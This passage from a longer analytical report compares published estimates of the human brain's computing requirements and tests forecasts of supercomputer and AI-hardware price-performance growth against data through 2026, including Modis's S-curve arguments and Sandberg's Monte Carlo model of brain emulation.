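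Joseph Carlsmith's study for the funder Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), showed that both steps are open to doubt. Besides finding edges and motion, the retina can anticipate movement, signal that an expected stimulus is missing and adapt to different lighting. The brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Multiplying Moravec's figure for the retina by these factors gives anything from 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain.

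Neural networks that predict the retina's output more accurately seem to need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s to model the whole retina, and scaling that up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. Carlsmith puts little weight on these estimates because the networks may use far more arithmetic than the task requires. The comparison still shows that a functional estimate depends heavily on what its author takes the function to be.

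Carlsmith tried the same method on the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. A network called EfficientNet-B2 can sort a picture into one of a thousand categories with about 10^9 operations. People recognise about ten images a second, so the network would need about 10^10 FLOP/s to match their speed. Carlsmith then had to guess what share of the visual cortex does comparable work, and how much more computing power the network would need to become as good as a person. He calls these two inputs "very made-up", and they lead to whole-brain estimates between 10^13 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

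AI Impacts based another estimate on communication, treating each spike that crosses a synapse as one step in a search through a network, a task engineers already use to test supercomputers. By this count, the brain performs between 2 × 10^13 and 6 × 10^14 steps per second. Eight leading supercomputers had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each step per second they could perform, and a brain with the same ratio would have between 10^16 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. There is no particular reason to expect brains to share this ratio, but the result is in a similar range to several other estimates.

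In 1997 Bostrom used Moravec's 10^14 operations a second as his lower estimate. For the higher one, he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, and rounded the result to 10^17. He attributed the thousandfold gap to redundancy. Large pools of neurons often have to fire together so that a signal is not lost in the noise, and a computer could replace a pool of a thousand neurons using much less computation. He saw no reason to think the retina was more redundant than the rest of the brain, since evolution should, if anything, have optimised a simple task like edge detection more thoroughly.

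But he also noted that engineers can use the lower figure only if they know how to replace those groups of neurons, and they might not learn how until somebody has already built a whole artificial brain. In that case, the first human-level machine would have to meet the higher figure, and only later machines would benefit from the lower one.

Kurzweil gives two figures, which differ in how much detail is simulated. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book, he estimates that a functional simulation of all brain regions would take 10^16 calculations a second. Simulating the important nonlinear behaviour of every neuron and connection would take 10^19, which he gets by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron, 100 transactions a second per connection and 1,000 calculations per transaction. He uses the lower figure in his forecasts.

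### Counting signals instead of time-steps

Carlsmith gives most weight to a method that resembles Sandberg and Bostrom's. They wanted to copy a particular brain, whereas he asked how much computing power would be enough for a system to do the cognitive tasks that people do. A process inside a neuron matters to those tasks only if it affects the signals that the neuron sends to other cells, so a model that gets those signals right can ignore or summarise everything else in the cell. Carlsmith added up the computing power needed for ordinary signalling between neurons, for learning, and for every other kind of signalling.

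For ordinary signalling, he assumed that each neuron fires, on average, between once every ten seconds and once a second. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, that means 10^13 to 10^15 spikes reach synapses each second. He allowed 1 to 100 operations for each spike that reaches a synapse, and up to a million FLOP/s per neuron for computing whether it fires. The total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith thinks learning would probably fit within the same range, partly because many of the changes involved are slow. The brain also signals in ways that this picture leaves out, such as through hormone-like chemicals that spread through the tissue, electric fields, and cells other than neurons. He accepts that these may be important. He claims only that they add little to the computation required, because each is slower, less precise, no more common, or less clearly relevant to performing tasks than ordinary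 spikes.

The brain's energy use gives a rough check. According to Landauer's principle in physics, erasing a bit of information takes at least a certain amount of energy. A computer running on the brain's 20 watts could therefore perform at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, even if each operation erased only one bit. With multipliers designed like today's, the maximum would be about 10^19 FLOP/s. The demands at levels 5 and 6 exceed both figures. If the brain's own processing resembles ordinary computer arithmetic, most of the work in such detailed models must go into simulating the brain's materials, much as a circuit simulation of a chip does far more arithmetic than the chip. Carlsmith does not regard the energy limit as a strict upper bound, because the brain might compute in ways that erase very few bits.

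In a 2020 report, Joe Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software, and that the chance of needing more than 10^21 FLOP/s is below 10%. He consulted more than thirty experts, but warned that the way he found them may have favoured people sympathetic to low estimates.

### Why the estimates differ so much

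| Estimate | Method | FLOP/s or similar |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Retina, scaled up | 10^14 |
| Carlsmith | Spikes arriving at synapses | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Carlsmith | Visual cortex, scaled up | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Kurzweil | Function of all brain regions | 10^16 |
| AI Impacts | Communication | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Bostrom | Synapses at 100 signals a second | 10^17 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Level 4 | 10^18 |
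| Kurzweil | Every neuron and connection | 10^19 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Level 5 | 10^22 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Level 6 | 10^25 |

Neuron and synapse counts explain little of this spread, since they differ by a factor of only about ten. The assumed firing rate has a larger effect. If Bostrom had used Carlsmith's rates instead of 100 signals a second, his estimate of 10^17 would have fallen to between 2.5 × 10^14 and 2.5 × 10^15.

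How often a model updates its synapses matters even more. Level 4 updates every synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not anything has happened there, which takes 10,000 FLOP/s per synapse. Carlsmith counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives, which comes to between 0.1 and 100 FLOP/s. The two estimates differ by a factor of between 100 and 100,000 per synapse, although they concern much the same biology. Zanichelli and colleagues also find that updating synapses only when spikes arrive can reduce the total by several orders of magnitude. The reduction is smaller in dense, busy networks, where something is always happening, and detailed neuron models are hard to run this way because their voltages change continuously.

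Beyond level 5, the estimates diverge because researchers disagree about which of the brain's components are relevant to its computing. Among the older estimates that Sandberg and Bostrom list, the philosopher Paul Thagard's is 10^23 FLOP/s, because he argued that the brain's computing elements might include individual protein molecules. Another, 10^28 FLOP/s, assumes that microtubules do the computing. Microtubules are thin protein filaments that help a cell keep its shape, and standard accounts of neural signalling do not give them a role in computing.

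*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* cites a later survey by Sandberg, in which estimates ranged from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s with a median of 10^19. The median is taken across estimates in the literature, so a method that many writers have copied is counted many times.

Carlsmith noticed that experts also start from different defaults. Some assume that a simple model of the brain is adequate until it is shown to leave out something essential, while others assume that all the brain's complexity matters until shown otherwise. Current evidence is too weak to overturn either assumption, so an expert's estimate depends largely on the default. One argument for the lower figures is that counting the parts of a brain may overestimate its computing power, just as adding up the computation needed to simulate each transistor in a computer chip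 would greatly overestimate the chip's.

The choice of estimate also affects premise 3, the step from enough computing power to human-level machines. The fallback for this premise is whole brain emulation, which probably needs level 4 or finer, at 10^18 FLOP/s or more. The figures near 10^15 apply to a machine that does what the brain does by efficient methods, which someone still has to find. A defender of the argument therefore cannot use the low figures and also rely on emulation to supply the software.

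### What large simulations add

Researchers have already simulated networks with as many neurons as a human brain, using simple model neurons. In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich simulated 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses on 27 processors, taking about 4.2 million seconds, or seven weeks, to simulate one second of activity. At 3 billion clock cycles a second each, the processors ran about 3 × 10^17 cycles in total. This is close to the demand listed for level 4, though a clock cycle is not exactly one operation. The network's connections were random, so it had none of a brain's knowledge or abilities.

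Simulating a brain takes memory as well as speed. Izhikevich had to regenerate the wiring at every step because storing it would have taken about 10,000 terabytes. In 1997 Bostrom expected speed to be the bottleneck, since computers had always had about one byte of memory for each operation a second, but that ratio has since fallen. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, performs 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s but has only 5.4 × 10^15 bytes of fast memory, or about 0.003 bytes for each operation a second. Sandberg and Bostrom's level 4 needs 8 × 10^15 bytes, so El Capitan has about two thirds of the memory it requires, though it exceeds the published speed requirement.

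Moving data between processors is a further constraint. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) simulated 32 vision-related areas of a macaque monkey's cortex, with 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses, in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*. By the level 4 recipe, this model needs about 2.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s to run in real time. It ran on 32 graphics processors (GPUs), each capable of up to about 10^14 FLOP/s, and still took fifteen seconds to simulate one second of activity. Golosio and colleagues identify the exchange of spikes between machines as the main bottleneck in large simulations of this kind, so a machine may need a much higher peak speed than the one estimated by counting operations.

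They also ran a simpler random network, which at its largest size held about 2.6 × 10^12 synapses on 1,024 GPUs. They estimate from memory use and set-up times that JUPITER, a European supercomputer, could hold 2 × 10^10 neurons and 10^14 synapses, roughly the scale of the human cortex. Zanichelli and colleagues report that another group used 14,000 GPUs for a human-scale model. Their own calculations suggest that a human brain of simple neurons, or of neurons with five compartments each, would need a cluster comparable to the largest that AI companies have built. Neither version includes the long-term changes in synapses that form new memories.

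More detailed simulations are still much smaller. Dueweke's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a model of a whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The model reproduces the cells' biophysics, which puts it close to level 5, but it has about forty thousand times fewer synapses than the 10^15 that Sandberg and Bostrom assume for a human.

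None of these projects tested which level is sufficient, because none compared the model's abilities with those of the animal. A simulated fruit fly comes closer to such a test. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), Eon Systems connected 139,255 simple spiking neurons, wired like those of a real fly, to a simulated body in March 2026. The fly walked, turned and groomed its antennae, but it could not form memories. This is modest evidence that simple neurons and a correct wiring diagram can produce some fixed behaviour, but it is no evidence about the level that learning requires, and a human-level mind must be able to learn.

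The difficulty of simulating a brain may have little to do with computing power. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but Carlsmith reported in 2020 that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Zanichelli and colleagues describe models that reproduce particular behaviours. A single modern GPU can run a simulated worm's nervous system, but researchers lack data on how each neuron responds to its inputs. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human brain emulation as "likely a few decades away".

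### Running a mind and training one

All these estimates concern the speed needed to run a mind once it exists. Modern AI systems must first learn by adjusting their internal settings over a very large number of examples. This requires a certain total number of operations (FLOP), however fast they are done, and that total can be far larger than the number needed for a single use. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much.

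If training takes T operations and the builders are willing to wait S seconds, they need a speed of T/S operations per second. The requirement H is the higher of this speed and the speed needed to run the finished system.

Suppose that a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s and that a person takes a billion seconds, nearly 32 years, to acquire an adult's skills. The total is 10^24 FLOP. A machine that matched the brain's speed would also take 32 years to do this computation. Finishing in 10^7 seconds, about four months, would require 10^17 FLOP/s, a hundred times the speed needed to run one mind. After training, the same hardware could run a hundred copies at once.

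The true total could be much higher or lower than this. The sum leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain a child starts with. Artificial systems may also learn less efficiently than people. AlphaGo Zero, a program made by the AI company DeepMind, played 4.9 million games of Go against itself during training, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. But a machine can learn from text and recordings that people have already produced, and it doesn't need to repeat everything a child does.

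Whole brain emulation avoids this kind of training because the scanned brain has already learned. However, computers must first turn the scans into a wiring diagram and then adjust the model until it matches recorded brain activity. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this adjustment to take a lot of computation, but they found too little evidence to estimate how much.

Builders can also use a less powerful computer if they run the emulation more slowly. An emulation that needs 10^22 FLOP/s to run in real time could run at a hundredth of that speed on a 10^20 FLOP/s machine with enough memory. A day's thought would then take more than three months. Running it would show that emulation works years before computers could run one in real time, though few employers would prefer such a slow emulation to a person.

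## The record of growth in computing power, and the forecasts made from it

Sandberg and Bostrom's dates for brain emulation assume that computing power would keep growing after 2008 as it had before. That assumption, and premise 1 with it, can now be tested against eighteen more years of data, though the result depends on the measure used. The largest AI machines have become faster very quickly, but mostly because companies spend far more on them. Computing speed per dollar has grown at roughly its historical pace, well below the pace assumed for the earlier of the two sets of dates.

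### What the datasets measure

The economist William Nordhaus compiled the longest record of price-performance, which begins in the nineteenth century. To compare adding machines with microprocessors, he combined the time each device takes to add and multiply with its memory and the length of the numbers it handles. Sandberg and Bostrom, who reviewed his data, report that price-performance was nearly flat until about 1940 and then grew exponentially, increasing tenfold every 5.6 years. Exponential growth in computing therefore began with one technology, the electronic computer.

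John McCallum's dataset covers the prices and speeds of off-the-shelf computers. In 2007 dollars, MIPS per dollar also grew tenfold every 5.6 years (margin of error 5.3 to 5.9). When Sandberg and Bostrom fitted the curve to twenty-year stretches, the times for tenfold growth clustered around 4.4, 8.7 and 3.5 years. Growth was slowest in the 1970s and 1980s, perhaps because manufacturers were selling cheap home computers with weak processors. Extrapolating from those two decades alone would have greatly underestimated growth in the 1990s.

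In 2006, Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee assembled more than a century of data on storing, moving and transforming information. They found fairly continuous progress even as one technology replaced another.

The TOP500 list, which has appeared twice a year since June 1993, ranks the fastest supercomputers whose owners submit a result. It ranks them by speed on the Linpack benchmark, in which a machine solves a very large set of linear equations, and does not include prices. Speeds on the list grew tenfold every 3.7 years between 1993 and 2008, faster than any of the price-performance series, because builders were also putting more processors into each machine.

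| Series | What it measures | Decade time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, after 1940 | Standardised operations per second per dollar | 5.6 |
| McCallum | MIPS per dollar | 5.6 |
| Linpack results with known prices | FLOP/s per dollar | 7.7 |
| Kurzweil's 1999 data | Computing speed per dollar | 6.7 |
| TOP500, 1993 to 2008 | Linpack FLOP/s, regardless of price | 3.7 |

### Slower growth on the TOP500

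In June 2008 the fastest machine on the TOP500 list was Roadrunner, with about 10^15 FLOP/s. In June 2026 the Chinese machine LineShine took first place with 2.198 × 10^18, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). This is about 2,100 times as fast, or tenfold growth every 5.4 years. If the earlier pace of tenfold every 3.7 years had continued, the leader would now be 34 times as fast as it is. Growth slowed even more at the bottom of the list. The 500th machine ran at about 9 × 10^12 FLOP/s in 2008 and 2.66 × 10^15 in June 2026, which is tenfold growth every 7.3 years.

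Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC*, find a clear break in the growth of average performance in 2013. Growth remained exponential afterwards, but only at the pace of Moore's law, doubling about every two years. *Green HPC* (2024), an earlier analysis of the same list, also places the break in the second half of 2013, whereas a 2015 study by the list's compilers traced the slowdown back to 2008. Other researchers attribute the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling, the long period in which smaller transistors also used proportionately less power. After it ended, engineers could no longer make chips much faster without overheating them.

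The ten fastest machines on the most recent list, from November 2026, are the same as in June. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) gives the combined speed of all 500 as 19.57 × 10^18 FLOP/s, up only 4.4% in six months. The total had risen by 25% in the previous six months, but LineShine accounted for more than half of that increase. Over the full year the total grew by 31%, a rate at which it would take 8.6 years to grow tenfold. *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that only 27 machines were new, the fewest in the list's history.

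The TOP500 has become a poor guide to the world's total computing power, so its slowdown does not mean that the world is building fewer computers. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, points out that AI data centres are taking the new hardware and that their owners rarely submit results. 翁 cites an estimate that companies have installed AI computing power equal to more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. At about 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, this comes to 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s. AI chips use less precise arithmetic than Linpack requires, but even after a generous allowance for the difference, they have some thirty times the combined speed of the TOP500. However, the break of 2013 came years before the AI boom, so the move to AI data centres cannot explain the whole slowdown.

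### How much of the growth is spending

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, measured what the TOP500 misses. They collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating, between January 2019 and March 2025. Performance grew 2.5-fold a year, while the cost of the hardware grew 1.9-fold a year after inflation. Performance per dollar therefore grew by

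2.5 / 1.9 ≈ 1.3

or about 30% a year, a decade time of about eight years. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for 70% of the growth in performance. The result is approximate, since the ends of the two error ranges allow anything from 1.1-fold to 1.5-fold a year, and the dataset covers only 10 to 20% of all AI supercomputers.

Pilz and colleagues also split the growth into the number of chips in a leading machine and the performance of each chip, both of which rose 1.6-fold a year. Performance per chip rose faster than the 30% gain in performance per dollar because the better chips also cost more.

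Spending used to play a smaller part. Bostrom recorded that in 1997 the US government ordered a supercomputer capable of 3 × 10^12 operations a second for $94 million, or nearly $190 million in 2025 dollars. Summit, the American machine that ranked first on the TOP500 in 2018, cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars and ran roughly 40,000 times as fast. Governments had paid about the same for a leading machine for two decades, so nearly all of this growth came from better price-performance. Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI was running by March 2025, cost about $7 billion, or 35 times as much as Summit. At the 16-bit precision common in AI, Summit reached 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s (a footnote by Pilz and colleagues misprints the exponent as 19) and Colossus reached 2.0 × 10^20, or 57 times as many. By this comparison, performance per dollar rose only 1.6-fold in six years. Comparing two machines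 is less reliable than fitting a trend to 57 machines, and public laboratories often get discounts that companies do not, but the comparison points in the same direction as the trend.

More recent figures for chips look better. Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*, agreed with the rate derived above. The research group Epoch AI now estimates that the performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, with an error range of 36 to 66%. It measures performance in bit-operations, a unit that allows for differences in precision. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and performs about 200 times as well, so it delivers 37 times the performance per dollar. Most of the money goes to Nvidia, whose high profit margins lower the performance that buyers get per dollar. Stronger competition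 could therefore raise performance per dollar for a while even if chips stopped improving.

Growth of 49% a year is a tenfold increase every 5.8 years, almost the same as in the long records of Nordhaus and McCallum. Growth of 30% a year is slower, but close to the rate Sandberg and Bostrom found for Linpack speed per dollar, a tenfold increase every 7.7 years. Price-performance has therefore kept growing exponentially, within its historical range, through the end of Dennard scaling and several generations of chips. This supports premise 1 well, but it is weaker support for the very fast growth at the top, where a tenfold increase takes only 2.5 years. If budgets stopped rising, it would take six to eight years.

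So far budgets have kept rising. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2, had the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Colossus had 200,000 H100s and similar chips in March 2025, so the leading site's capacity grew more than sevenfold in twenty months. At the trend rate of 2.5-fold a year, it would have grown less than fivefold.

### Testing the forecasts of 2008

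Sandberg and Bostrom's two price-performance formulas start close together but diverge quickly, because the supercomputer trend is much steeper. For 2025, the commodity formula gives 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP/s per million dollars, and the supercomputer formula gives about 250 times as much, 4.0 × 10^17. Colossus delivers 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s for about $7 billion, or 2.9 × 10^16 per million dollars. That is 18 times the commodity forecast and one-fourteenth of the supercomputer forecast, close to midway between them on a logarithmic scale.

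The comparison is approximate. Pilz and colleagues expect their cost estimates to be within a factor of three of the true cost in nine cases out of ten. The formulas also use 2007 dollars, and American consumer prices have risen by about half since then, so Colossus's score should be about 1.5 times higher. Neither the cost uncertainty nor the inflation adjustment is large enough to make the supercomputer forecast correct.

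Precision, the number of bits used to store each number, makes a much larger difference. A 64-bit number carries about sixteen decimal digits, and a 16-bit number about three. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory, so a chip can process many more of them per second. The Linpack results behind the supercomputer formula use 64-bit arithmetic, while the figure for Colossus is for 16-bit. TOP500 also lists results for a benchmark that lets machines do most of the calculation at lower precision, and ten leading machines ran it between 3.6 and 24.4 times as fast as Linpack. A Japanese machine with H200 chips, one of the two types in Colossus, ran it about 16 times as fast. Dividing the Colossus figure by 16 gives about 1.7 × 10^15 FLOP/s per million dollars at 64-bit precision, which matches the commodity forecast almost exactly. The supercomputer forecast is then more than 200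 times too high.

HPC7, a supercomputer first listed in June 2026, gives a similar result. The list includes its power consumption, 8.7 megawatts, but not its price. Colossus cost about $23 per watt of power consumption, and Summit about $15. At the higher ratio, HPC7 would have cost about $200 million, which should be right to within a factor of two or three.

| | Year | FLOP/s per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
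| Commodity forecast | 2025 | 1.6 × 10^15 |
| Colossus, 64-bit (estimated) | 2025 | 1.7 × 10^15 |
| Colossus, 16-bit | 2025 | 2.9 × 10^16 |
| Supercomputer forecast | 2025 | 4.0 × 10^17 |
| Commodity forecast | 2026 | 2.3 × 10^15 |
| HPC7, 64-bit (estimated cost) | 2026 | 2.8 × 10^15 |
| HPC7, mixed precision (estimated cost) | 2026 | 2.1 × 10^16 |
| Supercomputer forecast | 2026 | 7.5 × 10^17 |

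The best chip in Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e, offers 3.6 × 10^12 bit-operations a second per dollar. If a 16-bit operation counts as sixteen of these, a million dollars' worth of TPUs performs about 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. That is within about a factor of three of the supercomputer forecast for 2026, but the million dollars doesn't cover the other processors, the networking and everything else a working machine needs.

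Whether 64-bit or 16-bit is the fair standard depends on what the machine has to do. The formulas came from older measurements, so 64-bit arithmetic gives the like-for-like test of whether the trends continued. For AI, low precision is clearly the relevant standard, since developers train their models with it. Emulation probably falls somewhere in between. Sandberg and Bostrom allowed only one byte (eight bits) for each quantity stored in a detailed model, which suggests that 64-bit precision is unnecessary. But rounding errors can build up over millions of time-steps, so the arithmetic may need more precision than the storage.

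Lower precision can also add only a limited amount of growth, because designers cannot shorten a number below one bit. The move from 64 bits to 16 raised speeds about tenfold, and designers have since begun moving to 8 bits and below.

Both standards may overstate how well modern machines could simulate a brain. TOP500 also publishes results for a benchmark called HPCG, which spends most of its time fetching scattered data from memory. LineShine and El Capitan reach only about 1% of their Linpack speed on it. Simulating a network of irregularly wired neurons may be more like running HPCG than Linpack, which is consistent with the communication bottleneck in the macaque simulation.

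### What the test does to the emulation dates

Sandberg and Bostrom's printed supercomputer dates are correct for a machine costing $100 million, and Summit is a good check on them. The forecast date for level 4, at 10^18 FLOP/s, was 2019. At 16-bit precision, $100 million of Summit's cost bought about 1.75 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so the forecast came true on schedule. Under the formula, performance per dollar should have improved a further 42-fold over the next six years, but from Summit to Colossus it improved 1.6-fold. The arrival of chips with dedicated 16-bit circuits had made up for slower progress elsewhere and kept the forecast on track for a time.

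The dates for a $1 million machine can now be projected from Colossus instead of Roadrunner. The ranges below assume that performance per dollar grows by 30% to 49% a year from March 2025.

| Level | Commodity forecast | Supercomputer forecast, corrected | From Colossus, 16-bit | From Colossus, 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (10^18 FLOP/s) | 2042 | 2026 | 2034 to 2038 | 2041 to 2048 |
| 5 (10^22 FLOP/s) | 2068 | 2041 | 2057 to 2072 | 2064 to 2082 |

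These new dates are extrapolations too, and a few years of faster or slower growth would shift them. The dates fit the commodity forecast far better than the supercomputer forecast. A million dollars is unlikely to buy enough computing power for level 5 before mid-century, contrary to Sandberg and Bostrom's rough conclusion. A billion dollars would buy enough between about 2040 and 2047 at 16-bit precision, and companies already spend several billion dollars on a single site. Colossus 2, at about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s, is within a factor of seven of level 5.

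Sandberg and Bostrom's third formula forecasts the speed of the 500th machine on the TOP500. They printed its starting value as about 9 × 10^6 FLOPS, but the unit must be millions of FLOP/s, because the 500th machine of 2008 was a million times faster than the printed figure. With that correction, the formula gives 3.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s for 2026, and the actual 500th machine is about 130 times slower. Some of the shortfall comes from their assumption that such a machine would cost about $10 million. KAIROS, a French machine ranked 445th in June, draws only 46 kilowatts, which suggests a price near $1 million at Colossus's cost per watt. A $10 million machine would be about 13 times slower than the forecast.

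### Earlier forecasts

Bostrom's 1997 forecasts have held up well. He started with the fastest supercomputer at the time, which ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second, and assumed that the top speed would double every 12 to 18 months. At that rate, the fastest machines would reach his lower estimate of the brain's computing power, 10^14, between 2004 and 2008, and his higher estimate, 10^17, between 2015 and 2024. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14. Summit passed 10^17 in 2018, on the 64-bit Linpack benchmark. From 1997 to 2026, the speed of the leading machine doubled about every 17 months, near the slow end of his range.

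He was too optimistic in another postscript, from 2000, where he expected a Blue Gene machine to exceed 10^15 operations a second around 2005. No machine on the TOP500 reached that speed until Roadrunner in 2008. He was too pessimistic about who would own the best machines, since he thought AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years after the first supercomputer of a given power. By March 2025, the fastest known AI machine belonged to an AI company, and El Capitan, the largest public one, had only 22% of its performance, according to Pilz and colleagues.

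Kurzweil predicted that supercomputers would match the human brain by 2010. If the brain needs 10^16 calculations a second, he was only about a year early, since Japan's K computer passed that speed in late 2011. His forecast for personal computers was much further off. In his 1999 book, he estimated that the brain needs 2 × 10^16 calculations a second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it by about 2020. At Colossus's prices, $1,000 bought about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s in 2025, even at 16-bit precision. That is about 700 times less than his 1999 estimate, and 350 times less than his later estimate of 10^16. At growth of 30 to 49% a year, a $1,000 computer is still fifteen to twenty years from reaching the lower estimate.

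Moravec's forecast of human-like machines for $1,000 in the 2020s is more plausible, because he estimated that they need only 10^14 operations per second. In 2025, Colossus provided about 1/3.5 of that computing power per $1,000, so growth of 49% a year would close the gap in about three years.

The forecasts for the fastest machine did better than Kurzweil's for a $1,000 computer, partly because builders could add processors and, later, spend more money. Bostrom's success is therefore evidence about the speed of the best available machine, but little evidence about when the same power becomes cheap. It also does not confirm his estimates of how much computing power a brain requires, since computers can reach 10^17 FLOP/s on schedule even if that is not enough for a mind.

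### Modis's case that all growth levels off

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis reads the same history differently, arguing in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that every natural growth process that looks exponential eventually proves to be an S-curve. Kurzweil accepts this but expects growth to level off too late to matter. They therefore disagree about how high computing power will rise before it levels off, and Modis tries to show that the limit is low.

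Modis starts from the point at which an S-curve visibly departs from an exponential. He chooses a deviation of 15%, which a logistic curve reaches at 13% of its ceiling. He then looks for the "knee" of several growth curves, the time when growth begins to have a serious effect on society, and finds it between 7% and 13% of the ceiling. If computing and the other trends in Kurzweil's book were now at their knees, they could grow by a factor of at most about 14 before levelling off.

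Locating the knee is the weak step in Modis's argument. As he himself says, an exponential curve has no knee, and the apparent bend moves when the scale of the graph changes. He places the knee where he judges that a trend became important. For American oil production, he chose the early 1930s, when cars had replaced nearly all the horses in personal transport. But the mathematics doesn't tie social importance to a fixed fraction of the ceiling, so a technology could change society at a thousandth of its final level if people find enough uses for it.

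Modis offers more specific evidence about Moore's law. The doubling time had already lengthened, and Moore expected only three more generations of chips. Three doublings would multiply the number of transistors on a processor by eight at most. Modis also drew an S-curve through the data on Intel's processors, but he constrained it to reach a ceiling by the late 2020s, so the curve is not evidence for that ceiling.

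Growth since 2012 has exceeded these low ceilings. Intel's Poulson processor, which Modis used as his latest data point, has about 3 billion transistors, so his limit would be about 25 billion. Nvidia's H100 of 2022 has 80 billion, although it is a different kind of chip. Supercomputers have also grown by more than his general factor of 14. In 2011 the French supercomputer Curie ranked ninth in the world with 1.86 × 10^15 FLOP/s, according to Benhari and colleagues. The ninth-ranked machine of June 2026, Fugaku, is more than 200 times as fast. Modis also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18% of people to a ceiling of 33% within a decade, and to grow further only after a long pause. By 2024 about two thirds of the world's population was online.

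He was right that some trends were slowing. Performance on the TOP500 has grown more slowly since 2013, as his reading of Moore's law would suggest. The best energy efficiency on the list rose from 4.5 billion FLOP/s per watt in 2013 to 65 billion in 2023, but had reached only 73 billion by June 2026. But the inference that a slowdown meant a nearby ceiling has so far failed.

Modis's best-known fit concerns change in general rather than computing power. He gathered 302 "milestones" from lists by various authors, beginning with the Big Bang, and grouped them into 28 clusters that end with the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. He assumed that all 28 are equally important and defined a milestone's importance as the change it introduces multiplied by the time until the next one, so a milestone counts as bringing more change the sooner another follows it. He fitted a logistic curve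 and an exponential curve to the amounts of change. The logistic curve puts the peak rate of change in the mid-1990s and the next milestones in 2033 and 2078. The exponential curve put the next milestones in 2009 and 2015, with others following ever faster until change became infinite shortly after 2022.

Modis himself raises many of the objections to his choice of data. One list came to him without dates, so he added them. Another consisted of his own guesses, and a third was a biology assignment a professor had posted online. Only one of the lists covered the whole period with dates. He also concedes that people remember recent events better than distant ones, which could by itself produce the apparent acceleration. Another problem is that his last milestone dates from about 1995, so the logistic fit places the peak of change almost exactly where the data end, just as S-curves fitted to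 early growth tend to put the inflection point near the present.

His exponential version was wrong, since world-changing milestones did not begin to arrive every few days in 2022. This does not confirm the logistic version. The spread of capable AI systems since 2022 is an obvious candidate for a milestone well before 2033, but whether it counts depends on who draws up the list. Even if the general pace of change did peak in the 1990s, that would not show where computing power levels off.

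Modis sets a much higher limit on computing power than his other arguments suggest. Kurzweil had written of an ultimate 10^50 FLOP/s and beyond. Modis expects the limit to be at least 25 orders of magnitude lower, mostly because people will stop wanting more, just as they stopped asking for faster cars. This allows a ceiling as high as 10^25 FLOP/s, a thousand times what Sandberg and Bostrom's level 5 requires. A logistic curve with that ceiling would exceed most estimates of the requirement, so someone could accept Modis's view that all growth is logistic and still accept premise 2.

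## A simulation in which growth levels off

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated how often hardware would level off before it was powerful enough for whole brain emulation, one route to a human-level machine. The main version of his model assumes from the start that the hardware trend has a ceiling, so it tests premise 2 under an assumption that a sceptic about endless exponential growth should accept.

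A Monte Carlo model replaces each unknown quantity with a random draw, calculates the result and repeats this many times. The spread of results reflects how uncertain the inputs are. Sandberg ran his model 100,000 times.

### What happens in one run

Sandberg assumes that the first emulation needs a computer powerful enough to run a brain at the necessary level of detail, and a project that can afford it. It also needs technology that can scan a whole human brain at that level, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working program. Emulation arrives in the year the last of these is ready.

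Each run starts by drawing a random level of detail, which determines the requirement H. Sandberg followed the consensus of the 2007 workshop and centred the draws on detailed electrophysiology, roughly level 5, with a spread of about one level. The run then draws a computer budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely, so the median is about $32 million. The budget stays the same however long the project waits.

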